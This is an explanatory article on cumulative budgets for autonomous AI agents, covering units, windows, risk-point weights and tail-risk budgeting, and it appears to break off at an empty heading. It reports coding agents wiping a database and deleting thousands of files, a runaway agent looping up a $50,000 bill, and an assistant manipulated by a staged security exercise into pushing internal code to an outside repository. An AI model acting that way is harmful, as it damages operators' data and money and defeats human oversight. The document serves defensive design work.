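# Cumulative budgets for autonomous AI agents: units, windows, decay, resets and scope

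## What a cumulative budget is and why limits on single actions are not enough

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools in a loop, choosing each next step itself. A cumulative budget limits the total that an agent, or a group of agents, may consume or do over some period. The total can be dollars, emails, changed database records or anything else a program can add up. Operators, the companies and people who run agents, set these budgets because an agent can cause serious harm through many small actions, each of which is allowed when checked on its own.

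A tool call is a request that an agent makes to a tool. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a proposal for authorizing agents' requests before they run, lists moving money, querying databases, running code, sending messages and handing tasks to other agents among the things tool calls do. An agent that another agent starts this way is a subagent. A session is one continuous run of an agent, from the initial request to the end of the task, and it can contain one tool call or thousands. The software that enforces a budget normally sits outside the model, often in a gateway, which is a program that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse calls.

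### A refund agent without a total

Suppose a company's customer support agent may refund up to $50 per ticket on its own, and an employee handles anything larger. The agent closes 200 tickets a day. If it refunds $50 on every one, the company pays out $10,000 a day, even though every refund is within the rules. A badly worded update to the refund policy would be enough to cause this without any attack on the agent, and so would a forum post telling customers which complaint always gets a refund.

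The company therefore adds a ceiling of $1,000 in refunds per 24 hours. At $50 each, the agent can issue 20 refunds, and the 21st request goes to an employee. The most the company can lose to bad refunds in a day is now a tenth of what it was. The ceiling also delays valid refunds. If 30 customers have a fair claim to $50 on the same day, ten of them have to wait for an employee.

Tightening the $50 limit would be a poor substitute for a cumulative budget. Keeping 200 tickets within $1,000 would require a $5 limit, which would send almost every real refund to an employee and leave the agent little to do. Customers can also get around a per-ticket limit by splitting a request, for example by opening four tickets to get $200.

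### Permissions, per-action limits and rate limits

A permission determines whether an agent may take a given kind of action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, sets permissions by how much damage an action can do and where. On development machines, the agent may read and change things freely but needs approval to delete. On the live system, it may read freely, but a person must approve each change, and it cannot delete anything. These permissions do not depend on how many actions the agent has already taken. The design also gives every agent and every session a budget for tool calls, changes per time window, model usage and spending.

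A budget never grants a permission. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that meters agents roughly as an operating system meters programs. Its budgets limit how much otherwise allowed work may run, but a budget "does not authorize that work". For example, an agent that is only allowed to issue refunds cannot buy gift cards, even if it has $900 left in its budget.

A per-action limit caps how much an agent may do at once, like the $50 per ticket. Payment systems often combine it with a limit on the total. Under *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, a policy engine runs eight checks on each payment in a fixed order. The first compares the amount with a maximum per transaction, and the last adds the payment to the agent's rolling totals for the day, the week and the month. A payment goes through without a person if it passes all eight checks under any one of the agent's policies;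 otherwise it goes to human review. An agent with an everyday policy and a more generous emergency policy therefore has the permissions of both, and the loosest policy that fits a payment sets its limit. An operator who adds an emergency policy to the refund agent may raise the ceiling on ordinary refunds too, unless another check in that policy excludes them. AESP requires a person to authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions, which at least gives someone a chance to catch that mistake.

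A rate limit caps how fast an agent acts. If the refund agent can make at most ten refunds an hour, it can still make 240 a day, which is more than it has tickets, so the $10,000 day is still possible. A rate low enough to rule that out would be 20 refunds a day, or less than one an hour, and it would block the second of two customers with $8 claims in the same hour. Mathematically, a rate limit is itself a budget, with calls as its unit and a window of a minute or an hour. That window is too short to control the daily total, because older calls drop out of the count. For example, a limit of 60 calls a minute allows 86,400 calls a day.

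Designers tend to build limits on single actions and cumulative budgets separately. The gateway in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) authorizes each tool call individually, considering which agent is calling, for what task, and how sensitive the resource is. It throttles chains of requests that nest too deeply. It also adds up model usage and costs per task, per agent and per user. When a task exceeds its budget, the gateway ends the chain of calls and returns an error to the coordinating agent.

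### What a running total adds

Checks on agents differ in how much of the past they use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, separates systems that examine a proposed call and its arguments from systems that keep an explicit history and test how calls relate to each other. VIGIL, one of the history-based systems, checks the order of events and traces how values pass from one call to the next. A cumulative budget falls somewhere between these groups because it depends on the agent's past actions but reduces them to a sum. This makes it exact and means it takes little compute, but it leaves out everything about past actions except their amounts.

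*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines "risk accumulation" in conversations with a language model. A conversation shows risk accumulation if it violates a policy as a whole, every turn scores below the per-turn threshold, and a score computed from the history reaches the session threshold. The refund agent fits this pattern. The score of a turn is the size of one refund, never above $50, and the score of the history is the day's total, which can pass $1,000.

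Cumulative budgets suit conversations only partly, because harm in a conversation is seldom a sum. A user may collect harmless fragments that together make a forbidden set of instructions, and there is no natural quantity to add up. Mishra and colleagues therefore need trained models to score the history, and the quality of those models varies a lot. They measured how well each model ranks unsafe conversations above safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, scored near 1.0 on synthetic conversations but 0.695 on ones that people had written. On the human-written conversations, Qwen3Guard, another moderation model, scored 0.997, and their own model, trained only on synthetic data, scored 0.919. Software can add up refunds without such errors, so a budget is simpler and more dependable where harm grows with a quantity that software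 can count.

### The accounting agent

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case he attributes to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. A global financial company was using an agent to resolve discrepancies in its books. The agent could read and directly change the company's internal billing databases. It came across a corrupted null value, an empty field where the software expected data, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another in a loop, and each attempt triggered more paid calls. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. Pogorelec (2026) also covers the Mandiant report in *One runaway AI agent racked up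 a $50,000 cloud bill*.

The figures give about $3.33 per call and at least 250 calls a minute. Permissions did not stop the loop because the agent was allowed to make these calls. A per-action limit would have stopped it only if the limit blocked charges of about three dollars. A rate limit of 60 calls a minute would only have slowed the loss to about $12,000 an hour until somebody noticed. A ceiling of $1,000 a day on paid calls would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, a little over a minute into the loop.

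Churchill's remedy combines a cumulative budget and a cap on the call rate, both checked before each paid call, with a rule that an agent must stop and hand over to a person when it meets an error it cannot resolve. That rule would have ended the episode earliest, at the first failed format, but it relies on the agent or the software around it recognising that the agent is stuck. A budget works without that recognition. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* treats runaway loops as the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary.

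Billing alerts come too late to stop a loop like this. InfoQ (2026) reports a discussion among cloud engineers about Amazon's cloud service, which logs a call within minutes but doesn't show its cost in the billing data until a day later. Amazon's automatic budget actions follow the slower billing schedule, so someone with a stolen key can spend for hours before the block takes effect. One engineer calculated that a $14,000 loss would occur entirely within that delay.

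Software that counts usage at the time of the call can act sooner. *Concordat* (2026), a library for building agents, keeps a budget of tool calls, US dollars and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that providers bill for). It counts every model response and tool call against the budget, shortens the next response to fit the remaining tokens, and stops the run once any limited amount reaches zero. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's allowance comes out of the first one's. Concordat has no price data for models, so the application has to report the dollars itself. In version 0.0.3, the code that runs the agents ignored an exhausted dollar budget, so the budget tracked spending without limiting it. The developers fixed this in version 0.0.4.

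### The operator's bill and everyone else's interests

The accounting agent cost the company that ran it $50,000, and the disrupted transactions presumably also hurt the people on the other end of them. A $1,000 ceiling would have cut the bill by 98% but still allowed about 300 calls, enough for an agent with write access to live billing data to do plenty of harm. Churchill does not say how many calls changed records, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption a spending cap would have prevented.

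A spending cap on its own protects only the operator's money. An agent can send ten thousand misleading emails or delete a customer's files for a few cents in computing, which would use almost none of a budget set in dollars. The refund ceiling likewise doesn't limit wrongful refusals. If the agent misreads the policy in the other direction and refuses 150 customers who were each owed $50, the customers lose $7,500, but the agent uses none of its $1,000 refund budget.

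To protect other people, an operator has to count an agent's effects on them. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for groups of agents that delegate to each other, sets six limits at the start of a session. One caps computing cost. Two others cap the cumulative "blast radius" (roughly how much damage the session's actions could do in total) and the number of irreversible effects. The remaining three limit how far agents may pass work on, how sensitive the data may be and how actions may combine across different systems. The agents cannot renegotiate any of these limits, and the surrounding infrastructure does the counting.

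Even a budget in the right units can miss a harm that takes only a few steps. Pogorelec describes a test in which Mandiant's staff convinced a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise, and gave it an access token for a GitHub code repository they controlled. GitHub was on the company's list of approved domains. The assistant copied sensitive internal code and pushed it to the outside repository. Copying and pushing code is routine work for such an assistant, so a call limit high enough for an ordinary day would have allowed the transfer. A check on where the data was going could have stopped it, so operators need permissions and checks on data flow as well as budgets.

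### The parts of a budget

Every cumulative budget uses the same comparison. Let *S* be the sum of the charges for all past actions that still count, *w*(*a*) the charge for the next action *a*, and *C* the ceiling. The action may go ahead if *S* + *w*(*a*) ≤ *C*. If the refund agent has paid out $970 and the next customer is owed $40, the sum is $1,010, which is over the ceiling, so the agent passes the request to an employee. A customer owed $25 could still get the money at once.

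Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what goes into *S* and what happens when the comparison fails. Eight choices settle that.

| Part | What the operator decides | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What to count | Dollars refunded |
| Weights | How heavily each action counts | Every dollar counts as one; a refund to a brand-new account could count double |
| Window | Over what period to add up | The last 24 hours at any moment, or a day that starts at midnight |
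| Return of capacity | How spent allowance comes back | Each refund drops out after 24 hours, or the whole total goes back to zero at midnight |
| Scope | Whom the ceiling binds | One agent, or every agent that can issue refunds |
| Charging | When an action enters the total, and at what amount | The gateway adds the refund before it sends the payment |
| Ceiling | How much to allow | $1,000 |
| Response to exhaustion | What happens to the next action | An employee decides on the refund |

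A mistake in one part of a budget can undo the others. Suppose the company splits its 200 daily tickets among ten copies of the agent and gives each copy its own ceiling of $1,000. Each copy handles 20 tickets, refunds $50 on each and stays within its budget, but the company again loses $10,000 a day.

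## What to count: money, tokens, calls, records and messages

The refund ceiling is set in dollars because the company stands to lose money. Most other harms have no price, so an operator has to count something else that grows with the harm. Ideally, the gateway can read the size of each action from the request before the action runs, and the count comes from software that the agent cannot influence. None of the common units meets all of these criteria.

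### Money and tokens

A money budget can count what an agent pays out or what it costs to run. When an agent pays a refund, the amount is the harm itself, and the gateway can read it exactly from the request. The cost of running the agent is less certain, because the price of a model response depends on its length, which isn't known until the response is finished. Either way, a money budget barely counts harmful actions that cost almost nothing.

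A field named "budget" may not be a running total. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority from one agent to another, puts a ceiling in whole cents into a signed credential. The software that checks the credential verifies only that the ceiling isn't negative, and leaves adding up the spending to the system that runs the agents. If that system keeps no total, an agent with a 50-cent credential can use it ten times and spend $5.

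Token use is a proxy for the model bill and a rougher sign that an agent is stuck. The model provider counts tokens and reports the number with each response, but nobody knows the total before a task starts. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems. The most expensive run of a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' forecasts of their own token use were too low, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

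A trial run predicts a task's cost better than asking the model does. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that costs varied by a factor of only 1.34 between reruns of an identical task description. One eleven-cent trial run typically predicted the cost of other versions of the same task to within 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. An operator whose agent does repetitive work can therefore set a fairly tight token ceiling, while varied work needs a ceiling well above the expected use.

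Token use also grows much faster than the number of steps. In the set-up that Bai and colleagues studied, each round sends the whole conversation so far back to the model. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a session of ten steps reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 tokens, while a session of 100 steps reads 5,050,000, about 92 times as many. A $50 refund therefore uses far more of a token budget late in a session than early on. The bill grows more slowly than token use because providers discount text that they have recently processed. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, reports that Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal rate for such repeated input. A token ceiling therefore doesn't translate into a fixed dollar ceiling.

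A token budget is no better than a money budget at limiting harmful actions that use few resources. A command that deletes a database might take 20 tokens to write, while reading a harmless manual might take 50,000.

### Tool calls and write calls

The gateway can count tool calls by itself, and the size of each is known in advance because every call counts as one. A call ceiling is good at catching loops like the accounting agent's 15,000 attempts. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends capping both tool calls and tokens. Each call costs money for both the outside service and the tokens the model needs to process the result.

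Operators have to be careful about what counts as one call. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained models to complete tasks in simulated apps by writing short programs. They defined a step as everything the model writes in one turn, so a program that makes five requests to the apps is still one step. A model trained only to succeed made about one request per step. Models trained to stay within a step budget made about 1.9 requests per step when they had ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The prompt had recommended combining requests, so this was not improper, but a limit of ten steps allowed about 19 requests. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, reports both batches and actions. Clicking a field, typing text and pressing Enter in a single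 request counts as one batch and three actions.

The gap is much wider with bulk requests. According to Salesforce's *REST API Developer Guide*, one request can create, change or delete up to 200 records in its customer database and counts as one call against the customer's allowance. A command sent straight to a database has no such limit. To edit 10,000 customer records, an agent might need 50 Salesforce calls or a single database command, and a limit of 50 calls a day would allow either.

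Google weights Gmail requests by the load they put on its servers, which makes bulk changes even more attractive. Changing the labels on one message uses 5 quota units, while a bulk change uses 50 and can cover up to 1,000 messages, according to Google's *Method* reference page. With a limit of 6,000 units per user per minute, an agent could relabel 1,200 messages a minute one at a time, or 120,000 in bulk. In May 2026 Google changed its quotas, partly to guard against "unintended large-scale data egress" (data leaving in bulk). Reading a message now uses 20 units, but an agent can still read 300 a minute, or 432,000 a day, which is more than most mailboxes hold.

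The opposite trick is splitting, which the customers used to get around the $50 refund limit. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated an attacker who broke a $1.5 million transfer into pieces, each under the per-action limit. With only that limit, the whole amount went through. A cumulative budget in dollars at risk let through $459,000 however finely the attacker divided the transfer, because the pieces add up to the same sum.

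Counting only write calls, the calls that change something, tracks harm more closely than counting every call. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs outages and is allowed 20 changes to the live system. Somebody first has to sort reads from writes, which is awkward for a general database tool that can do either. Zhu and Wang's design translates each request into a standard description of its effect before counting it against the budget, so a change counts the same whether the agent makes it through a web request, a shell command or a browser. But a single write can still wipe a whole table, and a write budget does not limit an agent that only reads, however much confidential data it collects.

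### Records: events or distinct items

Suppose the support agent opens one customer's file 500 times in a day. That is probably a bug, and it exposes one person's data. If the agent instead opens 500 customers' files once each, it holds the private details of 500 people and could leak them all. The call count is 500 in both cases, but the count of distinct records is 1 in the first and 500 in the second.

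To count distinct records, the gateway has to keep a list of the ones the agent has already touched. Before each action, it adds only the records that aren't on the list to the total, and it refuses the action if the new total would exceed the ceiling. For example, suppose the support agent may open 200 customers' files a day and has opened 180. A request for 30 files, 15 of which it opened earlier, adds 15 and brings the total to 195. If all 30 were new, the total would be 210 and the gateway would refuse.

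The gateway can determine in advance how many records to count against the budget only when the request lists them. A command such as "delete all orders from before March" doesn't list them, so the gateway has to get a list from the database first or wait for the database to report what it changed.

Counting distinct records works well for privacy because most of the exposure happens the first time an agent reads a file. It works poorly for repeated changes, since an agent that credits the same account 500 times has touched one record. It also misses what Mishra and colleagues call aggregation leakage, in which harmless facts about one person add up over many turns until they identify that person, while the count of distinct people stays at 1. Counting distinct pairs of person and field (address, employer, date of birth) would catch some of this, though it wouldn't show which combinations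 are dangerous.

Some data doesn't come as records. *Agent libOS* also counts bytes, in files and in the requests and responses agents exchange with outside tools. A byte limit can stop an agent from copying a whole archive, but it is unlikely to stop the theft of a password, which is only a few bytes long.

### Messages and recipients

A ceiling on messages limits spam, complaints and damage to the sender's reputation. The mail server counts the messages, and the request lists the addresses, so the number of recipients is known before sending. But one message can go to many people, so a ceiling on messages alone doesn't limit how many people are contacted.

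Google lets a paid business account send 2,000 messages a day, each to as many as 500 people outside the organisation. Those limits alone would allow a million outside deliveries a day, so Google also caps outside recipients at 3,000 a day, which six messages to 500 outsiders each would use up. A separate limit allows 3,000 unique recipients a day, of whom 2,000 may be outside the organisation. Five messages to the same ten addresses count as 50 total recipients but 10 unique ones. The total measures the volume of mail, while the unique count measures how many people a false announcement could reach.

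Neither protects one person from receiving too many messages, which requires a limit per recipient. *MAGIQ* (2026), a system for governing agents that contact each other, keeps a counter for each pair of agents, and a rule can let a company's email agent make contact ten times. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, can allow exactly one message to one address. The agent must get that address from a designated directory, and the software checks it against the recipient before sending. If the directory is out of date, a single email can still send a confidential report to the wrong person.

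### Running time

Any computer can measure how long an agent has been running, and software can end the session at a set limit even though nobody knows beforehand how long the task will take. Time limits work well against slow, unnoticed failures. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that asked each other for clarification in a loop for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. If the cost built up evenly, a one-day limit would have kept it to about $4,300.

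An agent can do a lot of damage within a short time limit. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that a coding agent wiped the database in nine seconds. In TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, another coding agent allegedly deleted about 466 files a second, so a one-minute limit would still have let it delete some 28,000. A time limit also counts idle time, so an agent that waits an hour for a supplier's reply uses an hour of its allowance.

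### One total or several ceilings

A single total that converts everything into dollars can fail to limit serious damage. Suppose the refund company uses one for its $1,000 ceiling, counting refunds at face value and every tool call at one cent. On an ordinary day, the agent looks up 2,000 orders, sends 200 emails and refunds $900, for a total of $922. If a faulty instruction makes it delete 2,000 customer records instead of looking up the orders, the total is still $922. The remaining $78 would allow another 7,800 deletions, and withholding a single valid $50 refund would allow 5,000 more.

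The alternative is a vector, a list of separate totals called dimensions, each with its own ceiling. The comparison for a single total must now hold in every dimension *k*: *Sₖ* + *wₖ*(*a*) ≤ *Cₖ*.

| Dimension | Ceiling | Ordinary day | Day with the faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $1,000 | $900 | $900 |
| Order lookups | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Emails | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Customer records deleted | 5 | 0 | 5, then refusals |

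The 3,000 unused lookups don't let the agent delete a sixth record. Ye and Tan's framework applies the same rule to tokens, calls, rounds, searches, computing time and dollars. One of their examples allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls, ten rounds and $5, and the run ends when any of these is used up. They measure how close a run is to stopping by the highest share used of any one limit. On the ordinary day above, refunds would have the highest share, at 90%.

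Zhu and Wang's budget dimensions include currency, paid calls, risk units, disclosures to a particular recipient and counts of effects. Each dimension has its own smallest unit, such as a cent or one event, and its own rule for the most an action can use. Software may not convert one dimension into another unless someone with the authority to do so has approved the conversion. Without that approval, an agent with $200 left and no disclosures left can't use the money to make another disclosure. Mohammadi uses a single number when all losses are financial, and a vector when money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure have no common unit.

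A vector takes more work to set up and stops agents more often. If the company split its $1,000 into $700 for refunds and $300 for goodwill credits, a day with $800 in valid refunds would exceed the refund ceiling even if the agent gave no credits. When two dimensions share a unit, it is better to keep the $1,000 total and add a lower ceiling only for the riskier part, perhaps $300 on credits. Google's mail limits overlap in this way, and one message to an outside address can count against four of them at once.

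Operators also have to list the dangerous actions in advance. If the refund agent can change customers' bank details and the vector in the table has no dimension for those changes, the budget doesn't limit them.

### What each unit catches and misses

| Unit | Size known before the action? | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Exactly for payments, roughly for running costs | Excess payouts, large bills | Cheap deletions and mass emails |
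| Tokens | No, though software can cap each response | Long or stuck sessions | Short destructive commands |
| Tool calls | Yes | Loops | Bulk requests |
| Write calls | Yes, once someone has sorted reads from writes | Many separate changes | One very large change, leaks through reading |
| Distinct records | Only if the request lists them | Wide exposure or wide damage | Repeated changes to one record, facts that add up about one person |
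| Messages | Yes | High volume of mail | One message to thousands of people |
| Distinct recipients | Yes | Wide spread of a false or unwanted message | Many messages to one person |
| Running time | No, though software can end the session | Slow failures that nobody notices | Damage done in seconds |

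## Risk points: charging actions by the harm they could do

Separate ceilings keep an agent from using its unused lookup allowance for deletions, but the operator needs one for every kind of action, and an agent can come close to all of them on the same day. With risk points, there is a single ceiling, and more dangerous actions use up more of it. The operator writes a table that weights each kind of action by the harm it could do, and the gateway checks the running total against the ceiling as it would for any other unit.

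Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) use three weights in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. Reading adds 0 points. A reversible change, such as moving a file, adds 1. An action that is irreversible, is visible to outsiders or moves money adds 4. Under a ceiling of 20 points a day, the support agent could send five emails, edit twenty customer records, or send three emails and edit eight records. It could look up any number of orders.

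Refunds move money, so each would use 4 points, and the company would have to raise the ceiling to 80 to keep allowing 20 refunds of $50. The agent could instead use those 80 points to delete 20 customer records, four times as many as the separate ceiling on deletions allowed.

Iyer and Suresh Babu designed their weights to help software choose which tools to show an agent, not to keep a running total. The software scores each route to the goal as the number of steps plus, by default, twice the sum of the risk weights, and prefers the lowest score. A one-step deletion scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while a route with two reading steps scores 2. The exact weight hardly matters for choosing routes, and they report the same results with 3 or 5 in place of 4 once they adjust the multiplier. It matters a lot in a running total, where the ceiling of 20 would allow six emails at a weight of 3 but only four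 at a weight of 5.

### From secret documents to agents

The idea of a risk budget comes from government secrecy. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, wrote *Horizontal Integration*, a report for the Department of Defense. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the country to decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, and then share information up to that level of risk. One unit could be, for example, the risk of giving an average person with a Secret clearance one day's access to an electronic copy of one document. Riskier access would use more units.

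Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, pointed out that JASON had no method for calculating these risks, and proposed one. They defined risk as the probability of damage times its value. The value rises steeply with a document's sensitivity, and the probability depends on how far the sensitivity exceeds the reader's clearance. In their example, the probability that a reader leaks a level 4 document is about 17% with level 3 clearance and about 5% with level 4 clearance. If the document is worth $10,000, the risks are about $1,720 and $540.

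Cheng and colleagues then set two boundaries. The system grants access below the lower one and refuses it above the upper one. In between, it charges the excess over the lower boundary to the reader's personal risk budget. With a lower boundary of $600, it would charge the first reader $1,120 and the second nothing. Under this rule, a reader can open any number of documents just below the lower boundary without being charged. Their prototype closed that gap by deducting the full risk. The organisation chooses a maximum total risk and divides it among its employees.

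Few organisations adopted such schemes. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary permissions worked well enough for people, who act slowly, mostly mean well and fear being caught. Agents act at machine speed and have no such fear. RATION keeps separate counts of tool calls, write calls and tokens. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) adds that earlier designers worried about burdening employees with a charge on every decision, whereas an agent can check the charge before each action without tiring.

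### What goes into a weight

Published weights mostly depend on whether anyone can undo the action, how far it reaches, how sensitive the data is and how much money it moves.

It isn't always obvious whether an action can be reversed. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) puts sending an email in the same class as deleting data because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. Mohammadi charges each action for the loss he expects to remain after recovery. If a company can restore 90% of a $2,000 dataset from backups, the charge for deleting it would be $200.

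*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, separates the severity of an action from its reach. Leaking a password to a thousand people is as severe as leaking it to one, but has greater reach. *AURA-Eval* also distinguishes a $500 transfer from a $500,000 one, which three fixed tiers cannot do. A company that budgets refunds in points should therefore charge points per dollar refunded.

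*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) multiplies several risk factors to score each call. A call starts with 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points, depending largely on whether the tool's name and arguments contain words such as "search" or "delete". The software multiplies this by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending or 2.2 for irreversible actions. It then multiplies the result by 1.8 if the target is outside the company, and by up to 2.5 if the request contains personal data or secrets.

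Their rules give odd results for the support agent. The tool name "delete_record" matches one danger word, so a deletion starts at 6 points and ends at about 13. The name "send_email" matches two, "send" and "email", so an email starts at 12. An email to a customer then scores at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9 points, almost three times as much as deleting that customer's record. Pan and colleagues combine these scores with a language model's rating, which may correct the order, but an operator who copied only the rules would rank the email as riskier than the deletion.

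### What the weights imply

Any table of weights sets how much each harm counts relative to the others. With weights of 0, 1 and 4, one email counts as much as four record edits or one deleted record. The company can check whether it agrees with these ratios by estimating what a mistake of each kind would cost. The dollar figures here are invented for illustration.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Weight | Loss per point | Largest loss within 20 points |
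|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | $5 | 1 | $5 | $100 |
| Send an email | $20 | 4 | $5 | $100 |
| Delete a record | $500 | 4 | $125 | $2,500 |
| Read a file that then leaks | $2 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

The largest possible loss is the ceiling times the highest loss per point. To give deletions the same loss per point as edits, the company would have to charge 100 points per deletion, and a ceiling of 20 would then rule them out. A ceiling of 100 would allow one deletion, but also 100 edits. It is simpler to send deletions to an employee and use points for actions whose harms are closer in size.

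Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and add points for every minute an agent holds a permission. They say the weights don't estimate losses and serve only to make powerful permissions harder to get. An operator can use such weights to steer an agent, but can't convert a total of 20 points into a loss in dollars.

Scales for grading agents also contain exchange rates between mild and severe harm. The scale in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives the same score to actions that "likely" led to mild harm and actions that "possibly" led to severe harm. If "likely" means 80% and "possibly" means 10%, severe harm counts as only eight times as bad as mild harm.

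### When points add up

Adding points makes sense if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action, because the expected total is then the sum of the expected harms. If each of 100 emails has a 1% chance of a $20 mistake, the expected loss is $20 in total. This is true even if the mistakes have a common cause, such as a faulty template that ruins all 100 emails on one day in a hundred.

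Adding up risk points overstates harm that can happen only once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the chance per step. If *h* is 1%, the chance over ten steps is 9.6%, close to the 10% from adding the per-step chances. Over a hundred steps the chance is 63%, while adding gives 100%. The sum is too high for a harm such as the leak of one customer list, because a second leak adds little.

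Actions can also do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to that workspace's contents. Each step looks routine, but together they publish confidential data. Under the weights of Iyer and Suresh Babu, the three steps add up to 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 points, the same as if the file were a sales brochure. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that weights per tool miss such sequences, and Mohammadi regards assigning points to actions that depend on each other as the main unsolved problem of his budget. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the order of actions can also change the consequences, but a sum ignores order. Backing up a database and then deleting it scores the same as doing the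 two in reverse.

One remedy is to charge more points for an action depending on what the agent has already done. Parkinson and colleagues track whether a session has had access to untrusted input, to sensitive data, and to a way of sending data out or changing things. Charges are multiplied by 1.5 once a session has had one of these types of access, and by 3 once it has had two. The software refuses any action that would add the third, whatever budget remains. An agent that had read a web page and a confidential file could therefore not create a public link. They have not yet tested this design.

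Cheng and colleagues suggest adding a small surcharge to each item when a collection is more sensitive than its separate parts. If leaking 1,000 customer records together would do $100,000 of extra damage, each record would carry a $100 surcharge. The total is right for an agent that reads all 1,000 records but far too high for one that reads ten. Instead of using a fixed table, Lin and colleagues train a small model to judge the whole sequence of actions. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the long unsafe runs they tested, but an operator can't check its reasoning as easily as a sum.

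### Budgeting for rare large losses

A budget based on expected losses can allow a small chance of a very large loss, even when the expected losses are added up correctly. Suppose one kind of action always loses $10, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000. Both have an expected loss of $10, so a budget of $1,000 allows 100 of either. A hundred actions of the first kind lose $1,000. A hundred of the second kind usually lose nothing, but have about a 1% chance of losing $100,000 or more. The danger grows when many agents can make the same mistake at once. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring agents' actions, reports how concentrated the risk is alongside the average, because the average can be low even when one or two risks are large.

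Pan and colleagues built a budget around the worst outcomes. Their system, TAS, gives each run 20 points and works as follows:

1. TAS keeps a cumulative safety cost, the sum of the charges for all steps so far. Subtracting it from 20 gives the remaining budget.
2. When the agent chooses an action, TAS has the model generate 200 possible outputs for that step and scores the cost of each.
3. It sorts the costs, keeps those from the 95th percentile upwards (the 11 highest) and takes a weighted average that leans slightly towards the highest. This is the tail estimate.
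4. If the tail estimate is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead. If the two are equal, the step goes ahead and the run then ends. If the estimate is higher, TAS rejects the step, returns to the state before it and has the agent try another action. After, for example, three failed retries, TAS gives a fixed safe reply and ends the run.
5. After a step that goes ahead, TAS adds its actual cost to the cumulative total.

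Suppose a run has used 12 points and has 8 left. Of the 200 outputs for the next step, 189 would use 0.5 points and 11 would use 9. The average is just under 1 point, so a budget based on averages would allow the step. The tail estimate is 9, so TAS rejects it. With 10 points left, TAS would have allowed the step and charged only 0.5 points if the actual output was one of the 189.

On Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks, TAS reduced the success rate of malicious instructions in the user's request from 77% to 45%, averaged over four models. For instructions hidden in outside content, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. When there was no attack, the agents completed 64% of their tasks with TAS and 62% without it. The sampling and scoring raised the amount of computation to 2.34 times the original.

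Pan and colleagues also replaced the tail estimate with a plain average. Attacks through the user's request then succeeded 79% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence, which supports budgeting for the tail. In another comparison, removing the weights within the tail raised the attack success rate from 45% to 62.5%. This is puzzling because the largest weight under the published settings is only about 5% above the smallest, so removing the weights should have made almost no difference. Something else may have varied between the versions.

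Their false alarm rate is also misleading. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, they report that TAS wrongly flagged 36.68% of harmless cases, but that is exactly the share of tasks the agent failed to complete for any reason. By the same measure, the agent with no defence has a false alarm rate of 43.26%, although it flags nothing. The results therefore don't show how often the budget stops harmless work.

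### Who sets the weights and how errors come to light

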